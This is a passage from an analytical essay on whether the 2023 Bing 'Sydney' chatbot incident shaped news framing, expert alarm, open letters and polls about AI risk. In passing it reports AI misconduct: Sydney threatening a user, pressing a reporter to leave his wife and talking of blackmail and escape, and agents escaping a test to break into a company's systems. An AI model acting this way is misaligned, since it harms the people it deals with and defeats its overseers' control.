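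In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three researchers divided these up and judged that the core argument concerned a concrete near-term risk in 31, a hypothetical or existential long-term risk in 11, and no risk in 32. The increase after ChatGPT's release was mostly in pieces about near-term risks.

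Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians 14. No politician or computer scientist in the sample wrote about long-term risk. The pieces that did came from people in fields such as mathematics, philosophy and economics, and one mathematician wrote four of them. With so few articles, a single author can change the results. The team also did not report how often two coders would have agreed on the same piece.

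Two of the Swedish pieces, both published in Göteborgs-Posten, show the competing frames. On 18 February 2023, two days after Roose's column about Sydney, the newspaper ran an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity's future. Six days later it ran one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A member of the research team co-wrote the second article and left its coding to a colleague. The timing suggests a link to Sydney, but Bruinsma and colleagues mention ChatGPT in their summary of the first article and don't mention Sydney.

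*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. One of its seven categories, AI safety, failures and limitations, covers both programs that do not work and programs that escape control. This category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. In every country, the most common category was either harms to jobs, equality and the environment or the misuse of AI by malicious people. Political leaning may also affect which harms the news covers.

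In the American sample, Allaham and colleagues noticed that left-leaning outlets tended to cover AI safety and failures as problems with a defective product, complaining about crude guardrails that users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control over civilisation. The team supports this contrast with examples rather than counts, so it is more a lead for further research than a finding. Right-leaning outlets also gave more space to discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 36.1% of their articles against 24.9% on the left. One example was Gemini's pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour. In such stories, the suspected cause was political bias rather than a bug or a machine with aims.

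The same three researchers extended the work to 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Existential risk, which includes loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of 16,312 articles that reported harms. Societal risks, chiefly economic harm and deception, appeared in 50.6%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, 9.1% against 6.8%, but that gap is small next to the errors in the method. When the researchers compared the model's labels with human ones on 1,060 summaries, they found that the model had put 14.6% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. They also dropped the categories that the model handled badly, and the six they kept did not include the one for poor performance and service failures. The figures therefore suggest that rogue machines were a minority theme in the news, but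 they don't show whether defective products were a more common one.

None of these four studies isolates a chatbot incident. The later half of Ryazanov and colleagues' sample includes the Sydney incident, but also the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and they avoid claiming that any one event caused the change in language. A better test would take all the articles on a single incident, record the subject of each sentence, and track the wording from week to week. Some of these articles are already collected in the AI Incident Database. Allaham and colleagues downloaded 2,724 articles about 529 incidents from it and used them to add nine search terms to their six-country study.

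### Is it wrong to write that a chatbot threatened someone?

Some writers objected to human-like descriptions of Sydney during the affair. Willison (2023) posted a remark by the journalist Benj Edwards that it was "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing's chatbot had emotions. On this view, a reporter who writes that Sydney was sad or in love repeats a false impression that the product created. Such wording also gives readers less reason to ask who approved the release. Yet Edwards, in the same remark, called the system a "superhuman liar", so even a critic who held the company responsible found it hard to avoid describing the chatbot as if it had a character.

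Leahy said in TIME that people think of computers as running code in which somebody chose every behaviour, but "this was not coded behavior". Nobody at Microsoft wrote the threat to von Hagen or decided that the chatbot should make one. A reporter who avoids making the machine the subject of a sentence may therefore be less accurate. "Microsoft threatened a student" is false, and "the software malfunctioned" suggests a broken part that an engineer could find and replace.

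Leahy is right that the behaviour needs describing, and the chatbot is often the clearest subject for the sentence, but that doesn't justify every verb. "Wrote", "refused" and "insisted" describe the text on the screen. "Threatened" is defensible because a message can threaten its reader whatever produced it. "Wanted", "loved" and "resented" describe causes inside the program. The transcripts are poor evidence for those causes, because a model that had learned from love stories would produce the same words.

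A behaviour that nobody asked for could come from either a rogue machine or a defective product. Nobody tells a car's brakes to fail, but when they do, we still call the car defective and hold the manufacturer responsible. To call a chatbot rogue, we would need some sign that it was pursuing an aim, such as returning to it in new circumstances and finding new ways around obstacles. Sydney's repeated declarations of love to Roose look a little like this, but the earlier ones were still in the text that the model was continuing. Roose noted that he could have cleared the chat log and started over, and an aim that depends on the log is a weak reason to fear a machine with plans of its own.

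## Did Sydney cause the surge of alarm in early 2023?

In the first half of 2023, warnings that people could lose control of AI moved from specialist forums to the front pages. Sydney made news early in that period, so it is tempting to treat it as the cause. But it was one of several shocks within six months:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft launched the new Bing. The New York Times published Roose's conversation with Sydney nine days later.
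- 14 March: OpenAI announced GPT-4, which did much better than ChatGPT on standardised exams.
- 29 March: The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called for a six-month halt to training more powerful systems. The same day TIME ran an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who wanted all large training runs shut down worldwide.
- 1 May: The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google so that he could speak about AI's dangers.
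- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The institute dates its letter 22 March, but Yudkowsky wrote on 29 March that it had appeared that day.

Sydney could have alarmed people who had not worried before. It could also have made existing worry grow faster or led people to act on it sooner. Or people already alarmed by something else could have used it afterwards as an illustration. A passing mention of Sydney is consistent with all three possibilities, so the useful evidence is when people began to worry and what reason they gave.

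### Who said that Sydney had alarmed them?

Some people at the time thought Sydney was causing more people to worry about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was already worried, wrote in *AI #1*, a long roundup of the affair, that "a bunch of people who had not previously freaked out are now freaking out". He did not say how many. He mentioned that Paul Graham, a well-known investor in start-ups, found the Roose conversation alarming, but not whether Graham had worried about AI before.

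Mowshowitz himself was fairly relaxed about what Sydney had said. He thought the transcript showed a reporter coaxing a source, and he warned readers not to take a text-predicting system's answers about its feelings too seriously. That makes his account of other people's alarm more credible, though he could not know whether the alarm would last.

There is firmer evidence of a link in an essay published in late February by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that language models are intelligent, and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* began with Sydney's talk of harming and blackmailing users and escaping its confines. On Rempel Garner's own site, its subtitle was "Recent events beg the question". So a sitting politician had named Sydney as a reason to slow AI down a month before the Future of Life Institute's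 letter appeared. The essay's proposal was narrower than the letter's. As Marcus later described it, he and Rempel Garner wanted a temporary ban on releasing such systems widely, but not on research, until governments had rules in place.

Marcus was probably already worried before Sydney, though. *A very very brief history of AI so far*, a set of his slides adapted from a talk on 23 December 2022, has the subtitle "and why I am worried". He may have added those words when he reused the slides, so they are only a hint. Sydney seems to have led him to do more about the problem. In February 2023 he decided to give it most of his energy, and he used Sydney as the opening argument for his proposal.

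Marcus later signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but that does not make Sydney a cause of it. He saw the text only after a number of other people had signed, and he says he signed despite misgivings about its claims about how close artificial general intelligence was. Connor Leahy also signed, but he was already working on AI safety when Microsoft launched the new Bing.

### What did the letters cite?

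The pause letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither its text nor its footnotes mention Sydney or any other incident. To show how capable AI had become, the footnotes cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in the same model. They cite 12 works for the claim that AI poses serious risks, and 11 of these date from 2022 or earlier, so most of the case for the letter existed before the public had heard of Sydney.

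The letter's description of AI systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control" does fit Sydney well, and many readers in March 2023 would have thought of Bing. The drafters also had a possible reason to leave Bing out. James Koppel, who signed the letter, said that it aimed to get as many people as possible behind some common ground, and an anecdote about a chatbot professing love to a user might have made that harder. Sydney could therefore have influenced people who did not write about it.

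Interviews with the signatories are a better test. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to find out why experts had signed. The two students sent 143 emails, mostly to early signatories, and received 37 contributions. They also spoke to 21 signatories in person or remotely. In a written questionnaire, they asked open-ended questions about why people had signed and what made them nervous about AI, so anyone who had Sydney in mind could have said so.

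None of the people they quote names Sydney. The signatories worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Several also worried about how quickly people become attached to chatbots, and one of them, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, mentioned a man in Belgium whom a chatbot may have encouraged to kill himself. Benjamin Rosman complained that companies "double down" even when they see their demonstrations "doing ridiculous things". He may have been thinking of Sydney, but other companies had embarrassing demonstrations too.

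Many of the letter's signatories did not agree with it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but wanted a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the market. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears, and hardly anyone expected a pause. If Sydney had pushed many people towards fear of losing control of AI, the effect should have been visible among these signatories.

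The paper has limits. It is not peer-reviewed, only about a quarter of the emails produced a contribution, and it prints only short extracts from the interviews. Someone may have talked about Sydney in a passage the students did not use. Still, if Sydney was a major cause of the letter, it would be odd for it not to appear in any of the 37 people's explanations.

The sources mention the launch of the new Bing more than the chatbot's behaviour. Struckman and Kupiec mention the launch because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Yudkowsky's article in TIME quotes Nadella's boast on launch day that he had made Google dance. It also quotes an email from Yudkowsky's partner about GPT-4's exam results, but it does not mention Sydney's threats or declarations of love. Yudkowsky had already been warning about AI for some twenty years, so he did not need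 a chatbot to persuade him. He saw Bing as evidence that companies were racing when they should have been afraid.

The race and Sydney's behaviour are connected. Mowshowitz thought Microsoft had released an unfinished product because it was in a hurry, and Sydney's outbursts were the most visible result. But someone can object to the race without having a view about what Sydney said to Kevin Roose.

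The extinction statement of 30 May also mentions no incident, but it is only one sentence long, so the omission is almost no evidence of what prompted people to sign. The newsletter Obsolete lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as the statement's lead signatories, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies. Hinton's and Bengio's other writing and remarks are much better evidence.

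### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds?

Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. The timing fits Sydney and GPT-4 about equally well. His public reasons concerned how capable AI was becoming. Fortune (2023) quoted him saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Two days after the news of his departure, he told a conference that he was sounding the alarm. MIT Sloan reported that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but now saw a relatively imminent "existential threat".

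Part of Hinton's argument concerned hardware. Bengio, who credits him with explaining it well in a talk that May, says that copies of a digital model can share what they have learned far faster than people can, since human speech carries only about 39 bits a second. A system built on the same principles as human intelligence would then soon surpass it. This argument does not depend on how Sydney behaved.

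Bengio describes his change of mind in more detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls evaluating a draft of computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI. He understood the argument but did not feel that it affected his own work, because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two it had impressed him, so his change of mind began before the launch of the new Bing.

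He then saw progress in GPT-4's deliberate reasoning, which he had thought language models lacked. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also worried about AutoGPT, a program that turned a language model into an agent that could act on the internet. As he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He signed the pause letter, and his account does not mention Sydney.

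People are not always right about what changed their minds, and Bengio admits that cognitive biases probably affect his thinking. Accounts of his change also differ a little. TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, whereas he remembers first looking for its failures. His concern grew over the winter and spring, a period that includes the weeks when Sydney was in the news. His story makes sense without Sydney, but if Sydney did influence him, it probably affected his conclusion about control more than his new estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

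Other researchers were revising their estimates too. According to Obsolete, the median respondent to a large 2023 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanations for the change, since a chatbot's rudeness is little evidence of how soon AI will match human abilities.

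### Were Sydney and GPT-4 separate shocks?

Sydney ran on GPT-4, which complicates the question. The public did not know this until March, but some specialists guessed it within days. *AI #1* reprints a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who suggested that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned a GPT-4 model. He pointed out that Microsoft called the model more powerful than ChatGPT, that rumours of GPT-4's release were growing, and that Sydney repeated itself, as models with little fine-tuning tend to do. He was right about the model, but his account of how Microsoft had trained it was speculation.

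Gwern's account gave readers who believed it a reason for alarm in February that did not depend on what Sydney had said about love or freedom. By that account, a more powerful model than ChatGPT already existed, and a very large company had released it to the public with poor safeguards to beat a competitor. To these readers, Sydney was an early look at GPT-4. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the alarm came from the model's behaviour and how much from its power, and a specialist who later named GPT-4 as the reason might have been thinking partly of what happened in February.

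Russell more clearly used Sydney as an illustration. He had written a book about control years earlier, and he signed the pause letter. On a World Economic Forum podcast recorded after the letter, he said he had signed because regulation needed time to catch up with the technology, and he credited large language models, especially ChatGPT, with getting the world's attention. He later used Sydney to explain his worry that a model trained to imitate people, who write and speak in pursuit of goals, might acquire goals too. He thought Sydney's long attempt to break up Roose's marriage looked like the pursuit of such a goal, though he granted that there could be other explanations. When the presenter suggested that Sydney had gone rogue, Russell replied that he was not too concerned at the moment about GPT-4 going rogue in a way that people would struggle to manage, and that misuse by people was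 a more immediate problem.

For specialists, Sydney mostly illustrated worries they already had, and occasionally made those worries more urgent. Neither Bengio nor Russell says that Sydney was what first worried him, and nor does anyone Struckman and Kupiec quote. The pause letter would probably have appeared without Sydney, since it was prompted by the release of GPT-4 and called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It is harder to say whether as many people would have signed it.

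### Did Sydney alarm journalists?

The case that Sydney started the alarm is stronger for journalists. Marcus and Rempel Garner recall that Roose was at first so impressed by the new Bing that he wrote of being in "awe". About a week later, he wrote that a conversation with Sydney had deeply unsettled him. Hardly any other change of mind in this period was so quick and so clearly explained. But few reporters had an experience like his, and those who did were the most likely to write about it.

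Even that week, Sydney was not the only worry about chatbots. OpenAI published a post the same week, summarised by Mollman, that responded to complaints about ChatGPT's outputs since November, including complaints of political bias.

By spring, journalists were presenting Sydney as one event in a series. Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, described ChatGPT and its 100 million users, then the Microsoft chatbot that told a reporter to leave his wife, and then the pause letter. That order suggests that each event led to the next, but Murray does not claim this. *Heed the warning signs?* (2023), published in The Christian Science Monitor two days after the news about Hinton, described sounding alarms as a popular pastime of "the ChatGPT era".

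For the press as a whole, Sydney most plausibly sped up a surge of alarm that was already under way. Ryazanov and colleagues measured growth in coverage, but they compared six-month averages, which do not show whether the number of articles jumped in December, in February or after GPT-4. A weekly count would help, especially if it separated articles about Sydney from the rest.

### Did the wider public notice?

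Far more people used ChatGPT than Sydney. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January, according to Murray, compared with about a million early testers of the new Bing. Most of the public only read about Sydney, if they heard of it at all.

Online searches give some idea of what people wanted to know. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

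This is weak evidence about Sydney. Search charts usually show interest relative to the highest point, so "near zero" may mean only that few people searched in 2023 compared with August 2025. Someone who had just read Roose's column would also have been more likely to look up the Bing chatbot than "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so low interest in extinction suits their argument.

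The pause letter itself attracted a lot of attention. Struckman and Kupiec report that it gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, although the institute's page now shows 31,810. Even the larger figure is tiny compared with ChatGPT's audience, and people who sign open letters about AI are not typical of the public.

This evidence does not show that Sydney started or accelerated alarm among the wider public, or even gave people a familiar example of what worried them. Many people may have found the story disturbing without searching for or signing anything, so surveys are a better guide to what they believed. If Sydney did alarm them, it did not lead many of them to look up what governments could do about AI.

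## Did public and official opinion move after the incidents?

Americans had become more worried about AI before most of them could have heard of Sydney. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) surveyed 805 adults by telephone between 26 and 30 January 2023. It found that 55% were very or somewhat worried that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", up from 44% in April 2015. Most of the increase was in the share who were very worried, which rose from 16% to 25%.

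Monmouth published this result on 15 February, the day after Roose's conversation with Sydney and the day before his column about it. Stein-Perlman (2023) was discussing the numbers by 16 February in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*. Readers who go by the publication date may think the chatbot caused a rise that had already happened.

Tay appeared between the two polls, in March 2016, along with nearly eight years of other AI news that ended with ChatGPT, and 60% of the 2023 sample had heard of ChatGPT or similar products. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which is weak evidence against any explanation that relies on the news. It is weak because adults under 35 followed AI more than average and were also the least worried age group, so including them could hide an effect of the news on everyone else.

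Despite this rise, people were about as pessimistic about AI in general in 2023 as in 2015. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good to society went from 42% to 41%.

### What happened when pollsters asked again?

Few pollsters have asked the same question both before and after a chatbot incident. Gallup and Bentley University have published figures since 2023 on whether AI does more harm than good, most recently in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll asks about the harm and good AI does in people's daily lives. Its newest figures are in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, and the two earlier ones are in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.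 Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) repeats a question about trust in AI companies, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* tracks how people feel about AI. Reuters began a series with the polling company Ipsos in March 2026, and the September results appear in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

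| Poll and question | Earlier readings | Latest reading | Events in between, among many others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll: very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% (April 2015, 1,005 adults) | 55% (January 2023, 805 adults) | Tay, ChatGPT |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gemini, Grok |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (2025), 55% (March 2026, 1,397 adults) | 53% (September 2026) | Grok, then the agents' break-in of July 2026 |
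| Pew Research Center: little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (February 2026, 5,119 adults) | Grok |
| Rutgers University: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024, 4,767 adults) | 30% (July 2026, 5,154 adults) | Grok |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026, 1,277 adults) | AI companies' calls for a slowdown |

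Only Monmouth's question is about AI itself as a threat, and none of these series has results from both before and after the Sydney incident.

Gemini produced false pictures and a message telling a student to die between Gallup's 2023 and 2025 surveys, yet the share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good dropped by nine points over that period. The incidents may still have put some people off, but if so, something else moved opinion further in the other direction. Growing familiarity with AI may not explain the drop, because familiarity kept growing until 2026, when attitudes got worse again.

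That later deterioration followed a bad year for Grok, but worry about jobs is a more likely explanation. Opinion changed most among adults under 30. Gallup found that 47% of them thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, and over the same year the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%. People starting their careers have good reason to worry about that. They may also have been reading about Grok, although only 8% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they ever use it.

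Quinnipiac's figures allow a rough check on whether opinion moved after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. The big rise in its series, from 44% to 55%, came before March, and the September figure was two points lower. The incident was much closer to loss of control than anything Sydney did, but it had no visible effect on the answers. However, the question is about daily life, where a break-in at a software company hardly matters, so someone could have become far more afraid of losing control of AI and still given the same answer.

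The overall figure in Pew's series stayed at 59% because opposite changes in the two parties cancelled out. Distrust of AI companies rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Rutgers University found that, between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall level barely changed. The change of president in January 2025 is a likelier cause than any chatbot incident, because Republicans also overtook Democrats in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

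### Why can't two polls show what caused a change?

Two polls that ask the same question can show that opinion changed between them, but not why. For example, ChatGPT's growth, Sydney, GPT-4 and two famous open letters would all have come between a poll in January 2023 and another in July.

Polls used to measure a change in opinion often ask different questions. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a later survey, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would do so. The difference doesn't establish that concern about AI fell, because the second question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and respondents may have had any of these in mind.

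The choice of answers in a poll matters as much as the wording, so the two polls below can't reliably show whether opinion changed. In February 2026 Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after the break-in and a series of public warnings, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC put the figure at 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Those figures suggest almost no change. However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents raises its figure to 75%, which would mean that alarm had fallen by 11 points. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May and got 71%.

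Sampling error can hide a real effect or produce a false one. Suppose 30% of adults hear about an incident and it makes one in ten of them newly worried. That would be a large effect for one news story, but it would raise the national figure by only 3 points. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so most pairs of polls would not detect it. The rise from 36% to 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos series is about this size, so it could be a real change or sampling error.

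A better design would survey people before and after an event. Rutgers University did this by accident when it surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026, because news of the agents' break-in came out in the middle of that period. Its researchers could compare responses from the first days with those from the last. The comparison would be imperfect, since the survey filled quotas from online volunteers, and early respondents may differ from late ones. It would still be better evidence of the break-in's effect than the rise in anger since 2024, which might have come from job losses, data centres or politics.

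Pollsters also need to ask whether people have heard of the incident. If worry rises just as much among people who have not, something else is responsible. Greater worry among those who have heard of it does not by itself show that the incident caused the worry, because anxious people may read more stories about AI going wrong. Researchers can address this by questioning the same people before and after the incident, then checking whether those who heard about it changed more than those who did not. Pew already uses a standing panel, whose members it can question again. Experiments avoid the problem by deciding at random who reads about a failure.

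Morning Consult's *AI-Powered Search Engines Driving Concerns Over Accuracy, Bias* reports a survey of 2,205 US adults conducted from 17 to 19 February 2023, starting the day after Roose's column. Nearly two in three were concerned that AI could learn to function independently of people, a finding the article gives a few lines after mentioning Bing's threatening remarks. If the company had asked the same question in January, this would be the best evidence of how Sydney affected public opinion. Without that earlier result, the survey can't show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same.

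None of the survey questions cited here named Sydney, Gemini's pictures, Grok's posts or the agents' break-in. The closest was in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that large AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That question measured attention to the companies' warnings rather than to the incidents.

### Is loss of control what worries people most?

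Losing control of AI is usually not people's main worry about the technology, though many do worry about it. In Morning Consult's survey, three in four adults were concerned about the privacy of their data and seven in ten about misinformation. About two in three were concerned about job losses across the economy, and roughly as many feared that AI would act independently. The gaps are small, and respondents could express concern about every issue the survey listed.

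By October 2026 a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, conducted by Ipsos, found a clearer order. It asked which consequences of AI's growth carried a "high risk", and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports these answers:

- AI hacking into secure computer systems: 73%
- the loss of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make decisions without AI: 62%
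- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Extinction ranks last, but a third of the population is a lot of people to call the most extreme outcome on the list a high risk. The list also doesn't include loss of control itself. People could lose control of an AI system without going extinct, and the item about decisions is about dependence on AI, which can happen even if the system does exactly what its users ask.

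The top item is harder to interpret. People who answered "high risk" might have been thinking of criminals using AI to break into computers, or of an AI agent doing so against its developer's wishes, as had happened three months earlier. If many had agents in mind, then an incident did shape what Americans fear, but they regarded it as a computer security risk.

Polls have found more concern about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When a Quinnipiac University Poll asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In a poll from the same month, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026)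 found that voters leaned towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than loss of control.

The foundation, a think tank, also found that voters' biggest worry about AI was whether models are trustworthy and reliable, just ahead of losing jobs. That worry is closer to what the chatbot incidents were about than fear of extinction is. People who doubt that a model will give a reliable answer are doubting output control, though their doubt may come from a wrong answer to their own question rather than a news story about Grok.

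Fear of AI as a threat to humanity may have grown in 2026. A Quinnipiac University poll found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues, summarising several polls up to 2025, had described concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%. Quinnipiac's figure is well above that, and it followed a summer of news about agents acting on their own. But Quinnipiac was asking the question for the first time, with its own wording, and the result is close to what the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution in deploying AI, had found three years earlier. In the institute's poll of 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll*, about three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed that AI could eventually threaten human existence, and 86%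 of voters believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

The low and high figures can both be right, because saying that AI could eventually threaten humanity is a much weaker claim than calling extinction a high risk. The figures are lower still when people have to choose among dangers. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens in August 2025, a month after Grok praised Hitler, to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Sixteen percent picked robots or AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

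Some people hold several of these worries at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press about its October poll, said he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which, as he put it, robots come back and kill everybody. In that poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

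### Did worry turn into a demand for rules?

Support for regulating AI is broad, but it was already broad before Sydney. In January 2023, the Monmouth University Poll found that 55% of adults favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In July, after an alarming six months for AI, the AI Policy Institute found that 56% of voters favoured a federal agency. The polls used different wording and surveyed different groups, so the similar results don't prove that opinion stayed the same. Opposition, for example, fell from 41% to 14%. But 30% of the institute's voters gave neither answer, compared with 4% in Monmouth's poll, which suggests that the institute's poll made it easier for undecided people to avoid choosing a side.

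The institute also found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Organisations that want slower development have a reason to publish such figures. Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the pause letter, published similar ones two years later. Nearly three-quarters of adults in its poll supported slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Pollsters without that aim also find majorities for slower development, though the size depends on the answers people can choose from. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 55% said slowing AI down would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options that month, and 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems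 until their safety can be evaluated, while another 47% wanted them to slow down.

People can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue, though, and for years these opinions mattered little to them. Trippenbach and colleagues found hardly any public interest in AI regulation in search data from after the prominent warnings of 2023. In June 2025 they also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When the team tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, and jobs and children performed best. The team suggests that people push away reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

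An American poll a year later found the same gap between belief and priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. "Don't care" is too harsh, because respondents could choose only two issues and may have put the cost of living first because it hurts them now or because they think a politician can do something about it. Still, more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked other issues higher, so a story about a rude chatbot was never likely to send many people to look up AI policy.

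An incident that made an AI company look careless could increase support for regulation without changing what anyone believed about machines. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) analysed the 2023 wave of a national survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). People who saw greater risks in AI or trusted the government were more likely to favour slowing AI down or banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Losing trust in the companies may not cause that support, because a single wave shows which opinions go together but not which came first. Trust in AI companies is also so low that it can hardly fall much further. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies.

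### Did officials change their minds?

The best evidence on officials concerns local government. Hatz and colleagues asked local policymakers across the United States the same questions in 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a statistically significant increase in support for regulating AI. By the second survey, a majority of Republican officials supported government regulation, and the gap between the parties showed some signs of narrowing. By contrast, only 36% of Republicans in the general public favoured the federal agency described in Monmouth's January 2023 poll.

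This survey measures change better than most of the public polls, because its questions stayed the same and its waves were only about a year apart. It still cannot isolate the effect of Sydney or any other event of that year. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences, and they note that many analysts attribute the wider surge in AI regulation to the release of ChatGPT. They also expect support for regulation to jump again as AI advances. On that view, officials respond to what AI can do, and a chatbot that behaved perfectly would have affected them in much the same way.

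The finding is also about regulation in general, which local officials can want for reasons that have little to do with controlling a chatbot. A county commissioner might support rules on police use of facial recognition without an opinion on whether Microsoft could have stopped Sydney.

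## Why might one vivid conversation change beliefs about a whole technology?

The polls can't show whether Sydney changed anyone's mind, but psychology and risk research give reasons to think it could have. Researchers developed most of these ideas long before modern chatbots, while studying word lists, nuclear accidents and chemical waste. Together, the ideas suggest a chain of events. A chatbot writes fluently as "I", so readers respond to it as they would to a person. The conversation leaves a transcript that is memorable and easy to quote. Trusted newspapers retell it, and their readers draw a conclusion about machines in general. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

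### Why Sydney seemed like someone

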